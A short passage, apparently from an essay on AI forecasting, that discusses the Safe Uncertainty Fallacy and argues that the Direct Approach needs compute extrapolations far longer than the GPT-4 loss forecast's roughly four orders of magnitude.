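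Some people respond to failures like these by ignoring forecasts and assuming nothing unusual will happen. Astral Codex Ten calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, because an unreliable forecast can be wrong in either direction.

Forecasts of loss from compute for a fixed training recipe have a much better record. But the longest successful one, for GPT-4, extrapolated across only about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the Direct Approach requires extrapolating across more than 13.
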